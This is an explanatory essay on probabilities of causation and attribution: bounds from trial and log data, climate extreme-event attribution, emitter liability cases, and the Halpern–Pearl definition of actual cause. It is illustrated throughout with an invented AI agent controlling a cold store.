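Records of ordinary use can narrow the range because the choice of controller is evidence too. Suppose that after the trial, the staff choose the controller each evening and tend to give the agent the easier nights. Over 1,000 nights, the agent runs on 500 and loses 15 batches, while the standard controller runs on the other 500 and loses 18.

The log alone makes the agent look slightly better. But according to the trial, the standard controller would have lost 20 batches if it had run on all 1,000 nights. It lost 18 on its own nights, so it would have lost only 2 on the agent's nights. At least 13 of the agent's 15 losses were therefore harmed nights, and PN is at least 0.87. Tian and Pearl's general bounds, which need neither exogeneity nor monotonicity, are:

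[P(Y = 1) − p0] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [1 − p0 − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The lower bound cannot go below 0, and the upper bound cannot go above 1. Here p0 comes from the trial, and the other probabilities come from the log.

Neither the trial nor the log is enough by itself when the staff choose the controller. The trial describes an average night, and the agent's nights were easier than average. The log alone puts no limits on PN. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that a log alone limits PNS to between 0 and the share of cases in which the action and the outcome were both present or both absent. In this log that share is about 50%, which leaves a range too wide to be much use to the owner.

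Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of people given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those not given it, so the attributable fraction is only 0.125. In ordinary use, 2 of every 1,000 people who chose to take the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who chose not to. Among 2,000 people, 1,000 from each group, the trial's 1.4% rate implies 28 deaths if nobody had taken the drug. The people who avoided the drug account for all 28, so both of the users who died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 1.

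Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these figures. The result is also fragile, because the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0 if the trial's death rate without the drug had been 1.5% instead of 1.4%. Real estimates need margins of error, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) studies how much data it takes to estimate such bounds. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population. If the cold store's trial took place in winter and the log covers the summer, subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

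Combining the two sources can also show that monotonicity fails. If the agent never rescues stock, the overall loss rate in ordinary use must lie between p0 (2%) and p1 (5%), however the staff choose the controller. A rate outside that range would show that the agent sometimes rescues stock or that conditions have changed since the trial. The 3.3% rate in this log is within the range, but it could be even if the agent sometimes rescues stock.

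### Looking inside the average

A covariate is a feature of the case that the action did not affect, such as the weather or a patient's age. Suppose half the nights in the randomised trial were humid. On humid nights the agent lost stock 9% of the time and the standard controller 1%. On dry nights the figures were 1% and 3%. The averages are still 5% for the agent and 2% for the controller.

If last night was humid, PN is at least 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If it was dry, the lower bound is 0. The humidity figures help even if nobody recorded last night's humidity. At least 8% of humid nights must be harmed nights, which is 4% of all nights, so PN is at least 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. Dawid and colleagues show that the range calculated this way always lies within the one that ignores the covariate. The figures also rule out monotonicity, since the agent must sometimes rescue stock on dry nights.

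Data on a mediator, a step between the action and the outcome, can lower the upper bound instead. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, aspirin works entirely through an intermediate change that occurs in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of those who do not. Nine in ten people with the change recover, compared with one in ten without it. The overall recovery rates are still 30% with aspirin and 12% without it. However, the range for Ann shrinks from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76, even though nobody checked whether she had the change.

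An AI agent's log contains many possible mediators, such as the temperature setting it chose or the forecast it looked up. The aspirin calculation assumes that the drug affects recovery only through the intermediate change and that nothing else influences both that change and recovery. If the agent also affects the stock in other ways, the mediator may not help. In another example, which has a second route to the outcome, the mediator formula gave an upper bound of 0.95, looser than the 0.88 from the two rates alone.

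An investigator who knows only part of the mechanism can still use that knowledge. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses each piece of causal knowledge to rule out some mixtures of types, then finds the smallest and largest PN that the remaining mixtures allow. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for actions and outcomes with more than two values, which would suit a choice among four controllers or a batch that can be sound, damaged or lost.

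*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends PN to quantities such as the money a trading agent lost, without first dividing losses into large and small. It also explores the assumption, weaker than monotonicity, that cases which would turn out badly under one action tend to turn out badly under the other. This is plausible for the cold store, since a hot night is hard for any controller, and the paper finds that it can narrow the bounds substantially. For rare yes-or-no outcomes, it narrows them very little because it rules out only PNs above 1 − p0. The cold store's range shrinks from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.98, and Ann's to 0.60–0.88.

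### When the outcome would have come later

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) raises an objection that applies even when monotonicity holds. In its example, soldiers are exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but 18 cases would have occurred without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 0.25.

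If the radiation caused harmful mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the others, it caused six of the 24 cases, or a quarter. But suppose it made every case occur five years earlier. The six men who fell ill in the last five years of the period would otherwise have been healthy at its end, so the attributable fraction is still 0.25. Yet the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, because each man lost five healthy years. Both explanations produce the same totals, and studying more soldiers wouldn't show which is true without strong assumptions about the biology.

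Greenland and Robins use "excess case" for a case that would not have occurred within the period without the exposure, and "etiologic case" for any case to which the exposure contributed. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases. They argue that a law which compensates people only when the probability of causation exceeds 50% would be biased against claimants if it used this fraction as the probability. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a 2005 review, calls confusing the fraction with the probability of causation a common fallacy.

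The cold store has the same problem if, on nights when the stock would have spoiled anyway, the agent spoils it at 1 a.m. but the standard controller would have kept it sound until 5 a.m. PN for spoilage by 6 a.m. is still 0.60, but the agent has brought every loss forward, which matters if a customer was coming to collect the stock at 3 a.m. Changing the outcome to "spoiled by 3 a.m." solves the problem when everyone agrees which hour matters. Otherwise it may be better to estimate how many hours earlier the stock spoiled because of the agent, much as Greenland and Robins suggest estimating years of life lost.

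PN also can't be read as a share of the blame, because the PNs for different causes can add up to more than one. Suppose a worker left a door open last night, and the stock would have survived if either the door had been shut or the standard controller had been running. PN is then 1 for the agent and 1 for the open door. Greenland and Robins note that the attributable fractions for asbestos and smoking, among people exposed to both, add up to more than one. A court that ordered each party to pay its fraction of the damages could therefore award more than the whole loss.

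### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Dawid raised a more basic objection in 2000, arguing that conclusions may depend on untestable modelling assumptions about unobservable counterfactuals. The two coin rules illustrate this problem because they predict the same results for everything a trial can measure but imply opposite answers about every loss.

Pearl replied that science makes such claims all the time. Ohm's law gives the voltage a resistor would have had with a different current, and nobody dismisses that as metaphysics on the grounds that the resistor carried only one current at a time. He also pointed out that comparing experimental and non-experimental data can refute exogeneity or monotonicity. He argued that an answer about causes matters only if it affects a later decision, and the results of that decision will test the answer. For him, the claim that aspirin cured Ann's headache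 is a prediction about her next one, because people whom aspirin has helped before should benefit from it more often than average.

That last reply works only if whatever made the difference is still there next time. Ann's body chemistry and the cold store's ageing compressor may still be there, but last night's weather is gone. If every toss used a fresh coin, no sequence of bets would ever distinguish Y = U from Y = X xor U. Tian and Pearl accept a version of this limit. They consider it reasonable to treat background conditions as constant for physical devices and patients, but less so for economies, where outside shocks change quickly. PN is therefore harder to test for a trading agent than for a cooling system.

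Dawid has since moved some way towards Pearl. Dawid and Musio accept that questions about the causes of effects need counterfactuals, but they also allow models that redraw some of the noise in the imagined world. In the simple cold store model, keeping last night's heat load gives a PN of 0.60. Imagining a fresh night under the standard controller gives 0.98, since that controller saves the stock on 98% of nights. The loss rates are the same either way, so choosing between these values means choosing what the question means, and most people would say it is about last night's heat.

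Dawid and Musio therefore prefer to report the whole range, which they call an interval of ambiguity. For the cold store, the range lies entirely above one half, so the owner can conclude that the agent probably caused the loss without deciding whether monotonicity holds. In other cases the range will include one half. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8.

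## How do climate scientists attribute a single event?

Climate scientists ask the cold store owner's question about the weather: would this heatwave have happened without human greenhouse gas emissions? They can't run a trial, because there is only one Earth, and nobody has records of a modern world without those emissions. Instead, they run many climate simulations with the emissions and many without, and count how often the event occurs in each set. The two frequencies are estimates of p1 and p0, respectively.

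The field of extreme event attribution is about twenty years old, and researchers can now analyze events quickly. World Weather Attribution, a research group, ran its standard analysis of a June 2026 heatwave in Europe before it ended, according to Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026).

### An attribution study, step by step

Climate scientists first define the event by choosing a measurement, a region, a period and a threshold. In *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) estimated how often July in a rectangle of western Russia would be as hot as it was in 2010. About 55,000 people died that summer, and the year's crop production fell by a quarter.

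Scientists usually define the event after the disaster, which can make it look more surprising than it was. The rectangle covers less than 1% of the world's land, so a heatwave expected once in 250 years in any one area of that size will occur somewhere on the globe every few years. Rarity alone is weak evidence of an unusual cause, so the study has to compare the event's probability in two climates.

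Otto and colleagues made one comparison from weather records by fitting a curve to the hottest fifth of Julys between 1950 and 2009. They estimated that a July as hot as that of 2010 would occur roughly once in 1,000 years if the climate had not been warming, and roughly once in 250 years given the warming trend. These estimates are uncertain because sixty summers contain little information about such rare heat. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are 250 and 90 years, respectively.

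Climate scientists can also use simulations to attribute an event. Volunteers' home computers ran a model of the atmosphere about 1,600 times under 1960s conditions and 1,200 times under 2000s conditions. Heat like that of 2010 occurred once every 99 years in the first set and once every 33 years in the second. The attributable fraction is 1 − 33/99, or 0.67. The baseline is the 1960s climate, which was already slightly warmer than a climate without emissions.

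Even thousands of runs leave the ratio uncertain. At those rates, the first set would contain about 16 such heatwaves and the second about 36, and counts that small are consistent with any ratio from about 1.7 to 5.4. Many studies have had far fewer runs because detailed climate models are expensive to run, and Hannart and colleagues give 10 to 100 as typical. A hundred runs would probably contain no example of an event that comes once in 1,250 years, so analysts have to extrapolate from milder heat.

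Scientists then check the model against observations. Otto and colleagues found that hot Russian Julys came with the same pattern of high and low pressure in the model as in the records. But the model made the region 3 °C too hot on average, and its air pressure varied too much, so the team subtracted the extra heat and rescaled the variation. The attributable fraction for a heatwave depends on where the threshold lies, so it also depends on this correction, which is why the team described its results as illustrative only.

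Analysts then combine the evidence. In the Russian case, the records implied that warming had made the heat three to four times as likely, and the simulations implied three times. In *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, Smiley, Singh and colleagues describe the same practice for Hurricane Harvey, which dropped 50 inches of rain on parts of the Houston area in 2017. Several studies using different methods found that climate change had increased the rain. Such agreement is the strongest evidence when the methods are prone to different errors.

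Finally, researchers state their uncertainty, often in the vocabulary of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. A scientist who is 90% confident that emissions at least doubled the frequency of an event is expressing uncertainty about the ratio of p1 to p0. A probability of necessity (PN) of 0.9 means there is a 90% chance that this particular event would not have happened without the emissions. Hannart and colleagues prefer to report PN because it is about the event itself. But a PN calculated from best estimates leaves out the uncertainty in those estimates, so a careful study needs to report that too.

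### One degree out of five

Two 2011 studies of the Russian heatwave seemed to contradict each other. Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat was "mainly natural in origin". Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the heat record would not have been broken without recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

Otto and colleagues showed that both studies could be right, because Dole and colleagues had examined the size of the heatwave, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had examined the chance of a record. In the simulations, the warming since the 1960s added about 1 °C to a heatwave of this rarity. July 2010 was more than 5 °C hotter than average, so most of the extra heat came from a stalled high-pressure system that could have formed without the warming. But that 1 °C tripled the chance of a July at least as hot as 2010's.

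A small rise in the average can make extreme heat much more likely because extremes lie in the thin tail of the distribution. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.24 °C. A July at least 5.2 °C above average happens about once every 99 years. If the average rises by 1 °C, the same temperature is only 4.2 °C above the new average and is reached about once every 33 years.

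The same disagreement could easily arise over an AI system. Suppose the agent keeps the cold store half a degree warmer every night than the standard controller would, and a broken door seal then warms the stock by five degrees. The vendor can say that the agent contributed less than a tenth of the warming, the owner can say that losses have become much more frequent since the agent was installed, and both would be right. An investigator should say whether the outcome being explained is the temperature the stock reached or the fact that it exceeded the limit, and preferably give results for both.

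### This summer or this century?

The period matters as much as the measurement. Hannart and colleagues reworked one of the first attribution studies, on the European summer of 2003, and defined the event as an average summer temperature at least 1.6 °C above normal. They took its yearly probability to be p0 = 0.0008 without human emissions (once in 1,250 years) and p1 = 0.008 with them (once in 125 years).

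Emissions are set outside the climate model, so exogeneity holds by construction. Hannart and colleagues also consider monotonicity safe to assume, because it is hard to imagine weather that would produce a heatwave in a cooler world but not in a warmer one. Under both assumptions, PN is 1 − 0.0008/0.008, or 0.9, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.0072. The emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave, but very unlikely to be sufficient to cause one in 2003.

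They then redefined the event as at least one such summer in the 200 years up to 2003. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 15% without emissions and 80% with them. PN and PS are now both about 0.8.

Hannart and colleagues point out that a constant probability is unrealistic because the climate was cooler for most of those 200 years. The last row of the table is an invented variation in which the yearly probability rises linearly from 0.0008 to 0.008. PN falls a little and PS falls a lot, as Hannart and colleagues expected a more realistic calculation to show.

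| Event | p0 | p1 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave in 2003 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| At least one in 200 years, constant probability | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| At least one in 200 years, rising probability | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The 0.9 is also uncertain. The original simulations put the time between heatwaves at 350 to 2,500 years without emissions and 100 to 1,000 years with them. Hannart and colleagues picked one value from each range to keep the illustration simple. Using 2,500 years without emissions and 100 with them would give a PN of 0.96. If the values were 350 and 1,000 instead, the heatwave would have been less likely with emissions.

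Lowering the threshold also changes the answer. If the event is that the summer of 2003 was not unusually cold, emissions were almost certainly sufficient but unnecessary for it, since most summers would have met that threshold without them.

The right definition depends on who needs the answer. An insurer whose policy covers a single year needs the answer for that year, while a government planning for the coming decades has no special interest in 2003. The owner of the cold store wants to know about last night's batch, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the agent in a thousand stores wants to know how many losses to expect in a year. Someone could calculate several versions and publish only the most convenient one. Investigators of AI incidents could guard against this by writing down the definition before they run any simulations and by showing how much the answer changes under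 reasonable alternatives.

Precise definitions also answer the common objection that no weather event can be attributed to emissions because every event has many causes. Hannart and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a cause must be both necessary and sufficient. By that standard, a shot that hits a distant stranger would not be a cause of the injury.

### Holding the weather fixed

Comparing frequencies in this way is called the risk-based approach. Scientists learn little from it about the particular weather that produced an event. In the storyline approach, they take the actual pattern of winds and pressure as given and estimate what that weather would have produced in a cooler climate. They might simulate the same stalled high over Russia with less background warming and measure how much cooler the month becomes.

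They fix the pattern because physicists understand well how warming heats and moistens the air but are much less certain how it affects winds and pressure. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* also states that this choice assumes the same pattern could have arisen by chance in a climate without the warming.

This is close to the way Pearl calculates a counterfactual for a single case, by carrying over as much of that case's noise as possible. But a weather pattern counts as exogenous noise only if warming did not affect it. Suppose a certain heatwave can happen only under a stalled high. Then:

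p1/p0 = (ratio of the chances of the heatwave, given a stalled high) × (ratio of the chances of a stalled high)

A storyline study estimates only the first ratio. If a stalled high leads to the heatwave 30% of the time in today's climate and 10% of the time in a cooler one, that ratio is 3 and the attributable fraction appears to be 0.67. But the full ratio is 1.5 and the fraction is 0.33 if warming has also made stalled highs half as common, or 6 and 0.83 if it has made them twice as common.

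The storyline approach carries this risk, but it removes a lot of noise. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) places the methods on a scale according to how much of the weather they fix. Storyline simulations that start from nearly the exact state of the atmosphere fix the most. They are followed by studies that search the records for days with similar pressure maps, and then by studies that require only some broad feature of the circulation to match. Fixing more of the weather makes a real effect easier to distinguish from chance.

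The proposal to use storylines caused a bitter argument. According to Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, most attribution scientists reacted very negatively, and some said it weakened standards or abandoned scientific method. Lloyd and Oreskes accept that storylines may overstate the human contribution, but add that risk-based methods may understate it. They conclude that neither approach is right in every context, because the choice depends on which error would do more harm. That is sensible advice for choosing a method, but a court would still not know how large the contribution was. Where warming may have changed the weather pattern itself, it is better to estimate both ratios and acknowledge that the second is uncertain.

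The same issue arises with the cold store's night watchman, who stopped checking the gauges when the agent was installed. If we compare against a counterfactual without the agent but assume he still wouldn't check them, we miss part of the effect of installing it.

### Where the confidence is high and where it is low

In July 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*, their first assessment of the field in ten years. According to the report, confidence in attribution is highest for extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain. It is lowest for events too small for global climate models to represent, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, and for places with short or patchy weather records, many of them in the Global South.

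Accounts of the assessment differ on hurricanes. Smiley and three other committee members call confidence "relatively high" for the contribution of climate change to tropical cyclones. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or typhoons. A VX News summary, *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, places cyclones in the middle of the ranking, with droughts and wildfires. The accounts probably differ because scientists know more about how warming affects hurricanes in general than about how it affected any particular one.

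The behaviour of an individual wildfire also remains hard to attribute, although Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that the committee's chair, James Hurrell, listed dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. For every type of event, the committee rated its confidence about the causes of specific events below its understanding of general tendencies. This includes heatwaves, which are the best understood type.

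The assessment has critics on both sides. The climate scientist Michael Mann told Inside Climate News that weaknesses in the models almost certainly make them underestimate warming's effect on persistent summer extremes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts the evidence on extreme heat but contrasts event attribution with the IPCC's latest assessment, in which it sees mixed evidence for changes in droughts, floods and storms.

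The committee recommended that researchers apply several methods to the same event, agree on common standards and submit rapid studies to periodic peer review. It also called for better methods of attributing weather damage, which is harder to attribute than the weather itself. Damage depends on where people live and how well they can protect themselves, and it does not necessarily grow in proportion to the hazard. Smiley and colleagues report that climate change increased Hurricane Harvey's rainfall by roughly 20% to 38% and the number of flooded properties by a larger proportion.

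### One company among many

The cause considered so far has been everyone's combined emissions, but a person who wants compensation has to sue a particular party. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates how much economic damage each of 111 large fossil fuel producers has caused through extreme heat.

Climate scientists use a leave-one-out comparison. They simulate history with everyone's emissions, simulate it again without one company's, and take the difference. The calculation has three links.

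1. **From emissions to global temperature.** A simplified climate model runs 1,001 times with different plausible settings. Removing Chevron's emissions lowers the global temperature in 2020 by about 0.025 °C, out of more than 1 °C of warming.
2. **From global temperature to local heat.** Results from 80 simulations with detailed climate models show how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each region for every degree of global warming.
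3. **From local heat to income.** Past data on growth and temperature show what hot days cost. In tropical regions, an extra degree on the five hottest days cuts that year's growth by more than one percentage point. Regions usually recover within two or three years, and the calculation allows for this.

Callahan and Mankin repeat the whole chain 10,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain quantities each time. They conclude that the world economy would have been $28 trillion richer between 1991 and 2020 without the extreme heat caused by all 111 producers, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco's share of the loss is $2.05 trillion. Chevron's is $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

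The results are weaker for single events. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For Russia in 2010, the estimate is $2.8 billion, with a range from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Chevron's emissions have almost certainly caused economic losses overall, but it is uncertain whether they caused any in Russia that year. The single-event estimates also rely on an average relationship between heat and economic growth, and growth in a particular place and year may have responded differently.

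The baseline is a more serious difficulty, because the calculation removes a company's emissions but leaves the rest of the world economy unchanged. If Chevron had never produced its oil, other companies would probably have sold some of it instead. Losses rise almost in proportion to emissions in this model, so if competitors had replaced half of Chevron's output, its share of the losses would fall to about $1 trillion. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that they don't model such reactions, and that their counterfactual could equally describe a company that produced the oil but captured the emissions. This baseline is coherent, but a court might have a different one in mind.

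The estimated losses also depend on the date from which emissions are counted. A company responsible for 5% of all emissions since 1850 would account for $4.2 trillion of losses. Counting only its emissions since 1977, around when Exxon's scientists were predicting global warming accurately, gives $3.3 trillion, and counting from 1990 gives $2.5 trillion. The right date can't be determined scientifically, because it depends on when a company should have known better.

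Other critics, such as the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, dispute that anyone can link one emitter's carbon dioxide to particular harms, since the gas mixes quickly into the atmosphere. Claims Journal's *Climate Science Under Political Attack Reaches US Supreme Court* (2026) reports the institute's further objection that such a link would let anyone hurt by the weather sue any emitter anywhere. The point about mixing is weak against a leave-one-out comparison, which doesn't require tracing molecules, only knowing how much less gas there would have been without the emitter. The worry about lawsuits is reasonable, but it concerns liability rather than causation.

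### Why the shares need not add up

Leave-one-out shares can add up to more than the whole, like the PNs for the agent and the open door in the cold store. They add up to the total only if damage rises in proportion to emissions. Suppose two companies each cause one unit of warming, and the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the total warming. Together they cause $4 million of damage. Removing either company leaves $1 million, so each has a leave-one-out share of $3 million, and the shares add up to $6 million.

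The shares can also add up to too little. If either company's emissions alone would have been enough to push a flood over a sea wall, the town still floods when one company's emissions are removed, so both shares are zero.

Simulating each company alone doesn't solve the problem, because in the first example each would cause $1 million of damage by itself, for a sum of only $2 million. Hannart and colleagues recommend removing one influence from the full set rather than simulating it alone, because the but-for question is about the actual world with one thing missing. Shapley shares, which average a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added, do add up to the total.

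The discrepancy is small in Callahan and Mankin's results. The separate losses for the five largest companies add up to $9.39 trillion, and removing all five together gives about $9 trillion. The two figures are close because each company is a small part of the whole and the damage curve is nearly straight over that range. The discrepancy can be much larger for an AI incident, which may have only two or three causes.

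### What courts have done with the evidence

The best-known lawsuit over one company's share of climate damage is *Lliuya v RWE*. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015 because melting glaciers were swelling a lake above his home. RWE had produced about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or roughly €17,000. Dividing the cost in proportion to emissions is simpler than a leave-one-out estimate, but it ignores the possibility that damage doesn't rise in proportion to emissions.

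In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed Lliuya's claim against RWE but accepted much of his reasoning about causation. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains the court's view that, on the facts that Lliuya alleged, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, even though many other emitters had contributed. The court also reasoned that RWE could have foreseen such harm since the mid-1960s. RWE argued that its contribution was too small to matter, but the court answered that it had to compare the contribution with those of other emitters, and that RWE's was large by comparison.

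Lliuya lost because court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to count as an imminent threat. He proposed multiplying the risk by two to four to allow for further warming. The judges replied that the experts had already taken climate change into account, and that even the higher figure would have been below 5%. After that finding, no attribution study could have changed the outcome, because the risk was too small even if RWE and other emitters were responsible for all of it.

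Accounts differ on how far the court endorsed attribution science. Minnerop and Otto, in *Receding Glaciers, Advancing Law*, write that the judges relied on generally accessible scientific information to accept the link between emissions and harm, without further fact-finding. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the judges never assessed attribution science because the claim had already failed on the question of danger. The judgment therefore supports the principle that one emitter among many can be liable, but the court did not test a method for calculating that emitter's share.

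Storyline evidence has also been used in a lawsuit against the US government, *Juliana v United States*. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) describes how the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used it to argue that warming had harmed or would harm the plaintiffs.

In the United States, disputes about who may sue have mostly come before disputes about cause. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued oil companies in state court in 2018, when attribution science was just becoming known, and their complaint did not cite it. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case, *Suncor v Boulder County*, on 5 October 2026. The main issue was whether federal law prevents such claims under state law (pre-emption). The companies argued in their brief that greenhouse gases "cannot be unmixed and traced to their sources", and an environmental group replied with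 a brief on attribution research, but the justices can decide the case without settling that argument.

Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as sceptical of Boulder's case, while *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) noted that some justices also seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. The ruling could decide what happens to more than two dozen similar claims, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). If the companies win on pre-emption, those claims could end before a judge weighs any evidence about causation.

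### What an investigator of AI systems would need

Engineers who applied this method to an AI agent would have a large advantage, because they can usually run the agent itself. Climate scientists have to simulate the supposed cause as well as its surroundings.

To estimate p0, the investigator has to simulate how the cold store would have responded to settings that nobody chose that night. This is the hard part, but it is feasible for a building because engineers know how heat passes through insulation, and the store has records of outdoor temperatures, door openings and the compressor's power use. They could build the simulator from some of the records and test it on the others. It should reproduce the 2% loss rate under the standard controller for the right reasons, with losses on the hot, busy nights when they occurred.

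Small errors in the simulator can reverse a conclusion. Suppose heat loads follow a bell curve, and the simulator makes every night one standard deviation too hot. The simulated loss rates would be 25.9% under the agent and 14.6% under the standard controller, instead of 5% and 2%. Assuming monotonicity, PN would fall from 0.60 to 0.44, and a court using a threshold of one half would reach the opposite verdict. Otto and colleagues could find and correct their model's 3 °C error because they had decades of Russian temperatures to compare with the model's output. A company that installed its agent last month may have very little to check its simulator against, unless it kept the standard controller's records.

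People and markets are harder to simulate than buildings because they react to what the agent does. Replaying last month's recorded prices to a trading agent is reasonable if its orders were too small to move those prices, but not if it sold enough to start a panic. A chatbot's user might have asked a different second question after a different first answer. An investigator could use another language model to play the user, but would have to show that it responds as real users do, including in the rare conversations that end badly. Without a simulator that has passed tests of this kind, the investigator has no credible p0, however many times the agent is run.

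## What counts as an actual cause?

The probability of necessity (PN) depends on whether the outcome would have happened without the action. Lawyers call this question the but-for test. It usually works well, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases where almost everyone agrees about the cause. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for a better definition of an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome.

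Three more invented nights at the cold store show the difficulty.

At 8 p.m. on Monday, the agent switches off the cooling by mistake. In the same minute, the power fails and stays off until morning. Either event alone would have spoiled the stock.

On Tuesday, the agent makes the same mistake at 6 p.m., and the stock spoils by 10 p.m. The power fails at midnight. If the stock had still been good, the power failure would have spoiled it by 4 a.m.

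On Wednesday, the compressor breaks down at 9 p.m. through no fault of the agent. The agent should text the manager, who would have moved the stock in time, but it doesn't.

Philosophers call Monday's problem overdetermination. The agent's mistake and the power failure were each enough to spoil the stock, so removing only one of them would not have prevented the loss. The but-for test therefore implies that neither event caused the loss, and that the ruined batch had no cause.

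Tuesday is a case of pre-emption, in which one event brings about the outcome before another can. Under the but-for test, the agent's mistake is again not a cause, even though it spoiled the stock, because the later power failure would have spoiled the stock anyway. Redefining the outcome as "spoiled by midnight" would fix this, but no time limit would fix Monday's case.

Wednesday's loss follows an omission. The missing message passes the but-for test, which seems right, but so does any other unsent message that would have prevented the loss. A passing lorry driver could have noticed the silent compressor and phoned the manager, so by this test the driver also caused the loss.

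### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The best-known alternative comes from Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and we use this modified version here. It applies to a structural causal model with a known setting of the exogenous noise. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

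- **AC1.** The suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, W, such that the outcome would not have happened if the suspected cause had been different and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the suspected cause meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 is:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

M is the model, and u is the setting of the noise. X now stands for any suspected cause, and x′ is a value X did not have. w stands for the values W actually had, and ¬φ means that the outcome φ does not happen. Together, W, w and x′ form a witness to the causal claim. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

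The 2001 version let W take values it never had, which led to odd results. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun counts as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The modified version rules this out by holding W at its actual values.

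For Monday, let E be 1 if the agent makes its mistake and F be 1 if the power fails. The equation is:

Y = 1 if E = 1 or F = 1

Changing E to 0 doesn't save the stock, because F is still 1, and holding F at its actual value keeps it at 1. The mistake alone is therefore not an actual cause, and neither is the power failure alone. Changing both saves the stock, so together they are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under this definition.

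For Tuesday we need two more variables. B is 1 if the stock spoils before midnight, and A is 1 if it is still sound at midnight and spoils afterwards:

B = E

A = 1 if F = 1 and B = 0

Y = 1 if B = 1 or A = 1

On the actual night, B was 1 and A was 0. If we put A in W, hold it at 0 and change E to 0, B also becomes 0 and the stock survives, so the agent's mistake is an actual cause. The same method doesn't show that the power failure was a cause, because if we change F to 0, the mistake still spoils the stock before midnight, whichever variables we hold fixed.

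This gives the right answer only because the model includes B and A. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concludes that, in general, a model of pre-emption needs a variable that shows which process did the damage. If two people shoot at a victim from opposite sides, for example, the side on which the fatal bullet entered shows who the killer was. In the cold store, time-stamped thermometer readings would serve the same purpose, but a company that checks the temperature only in the morning can't tell Tuesday's loss from Monday's.

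For Wednesday, let D be 1 if the compressor breaks down and N be 1 if the agent sends its message. The stock spoils if D = 1 and N = 0. Changing either value saves it, so the breakdown and the missing message are both actual causes, with W empty.

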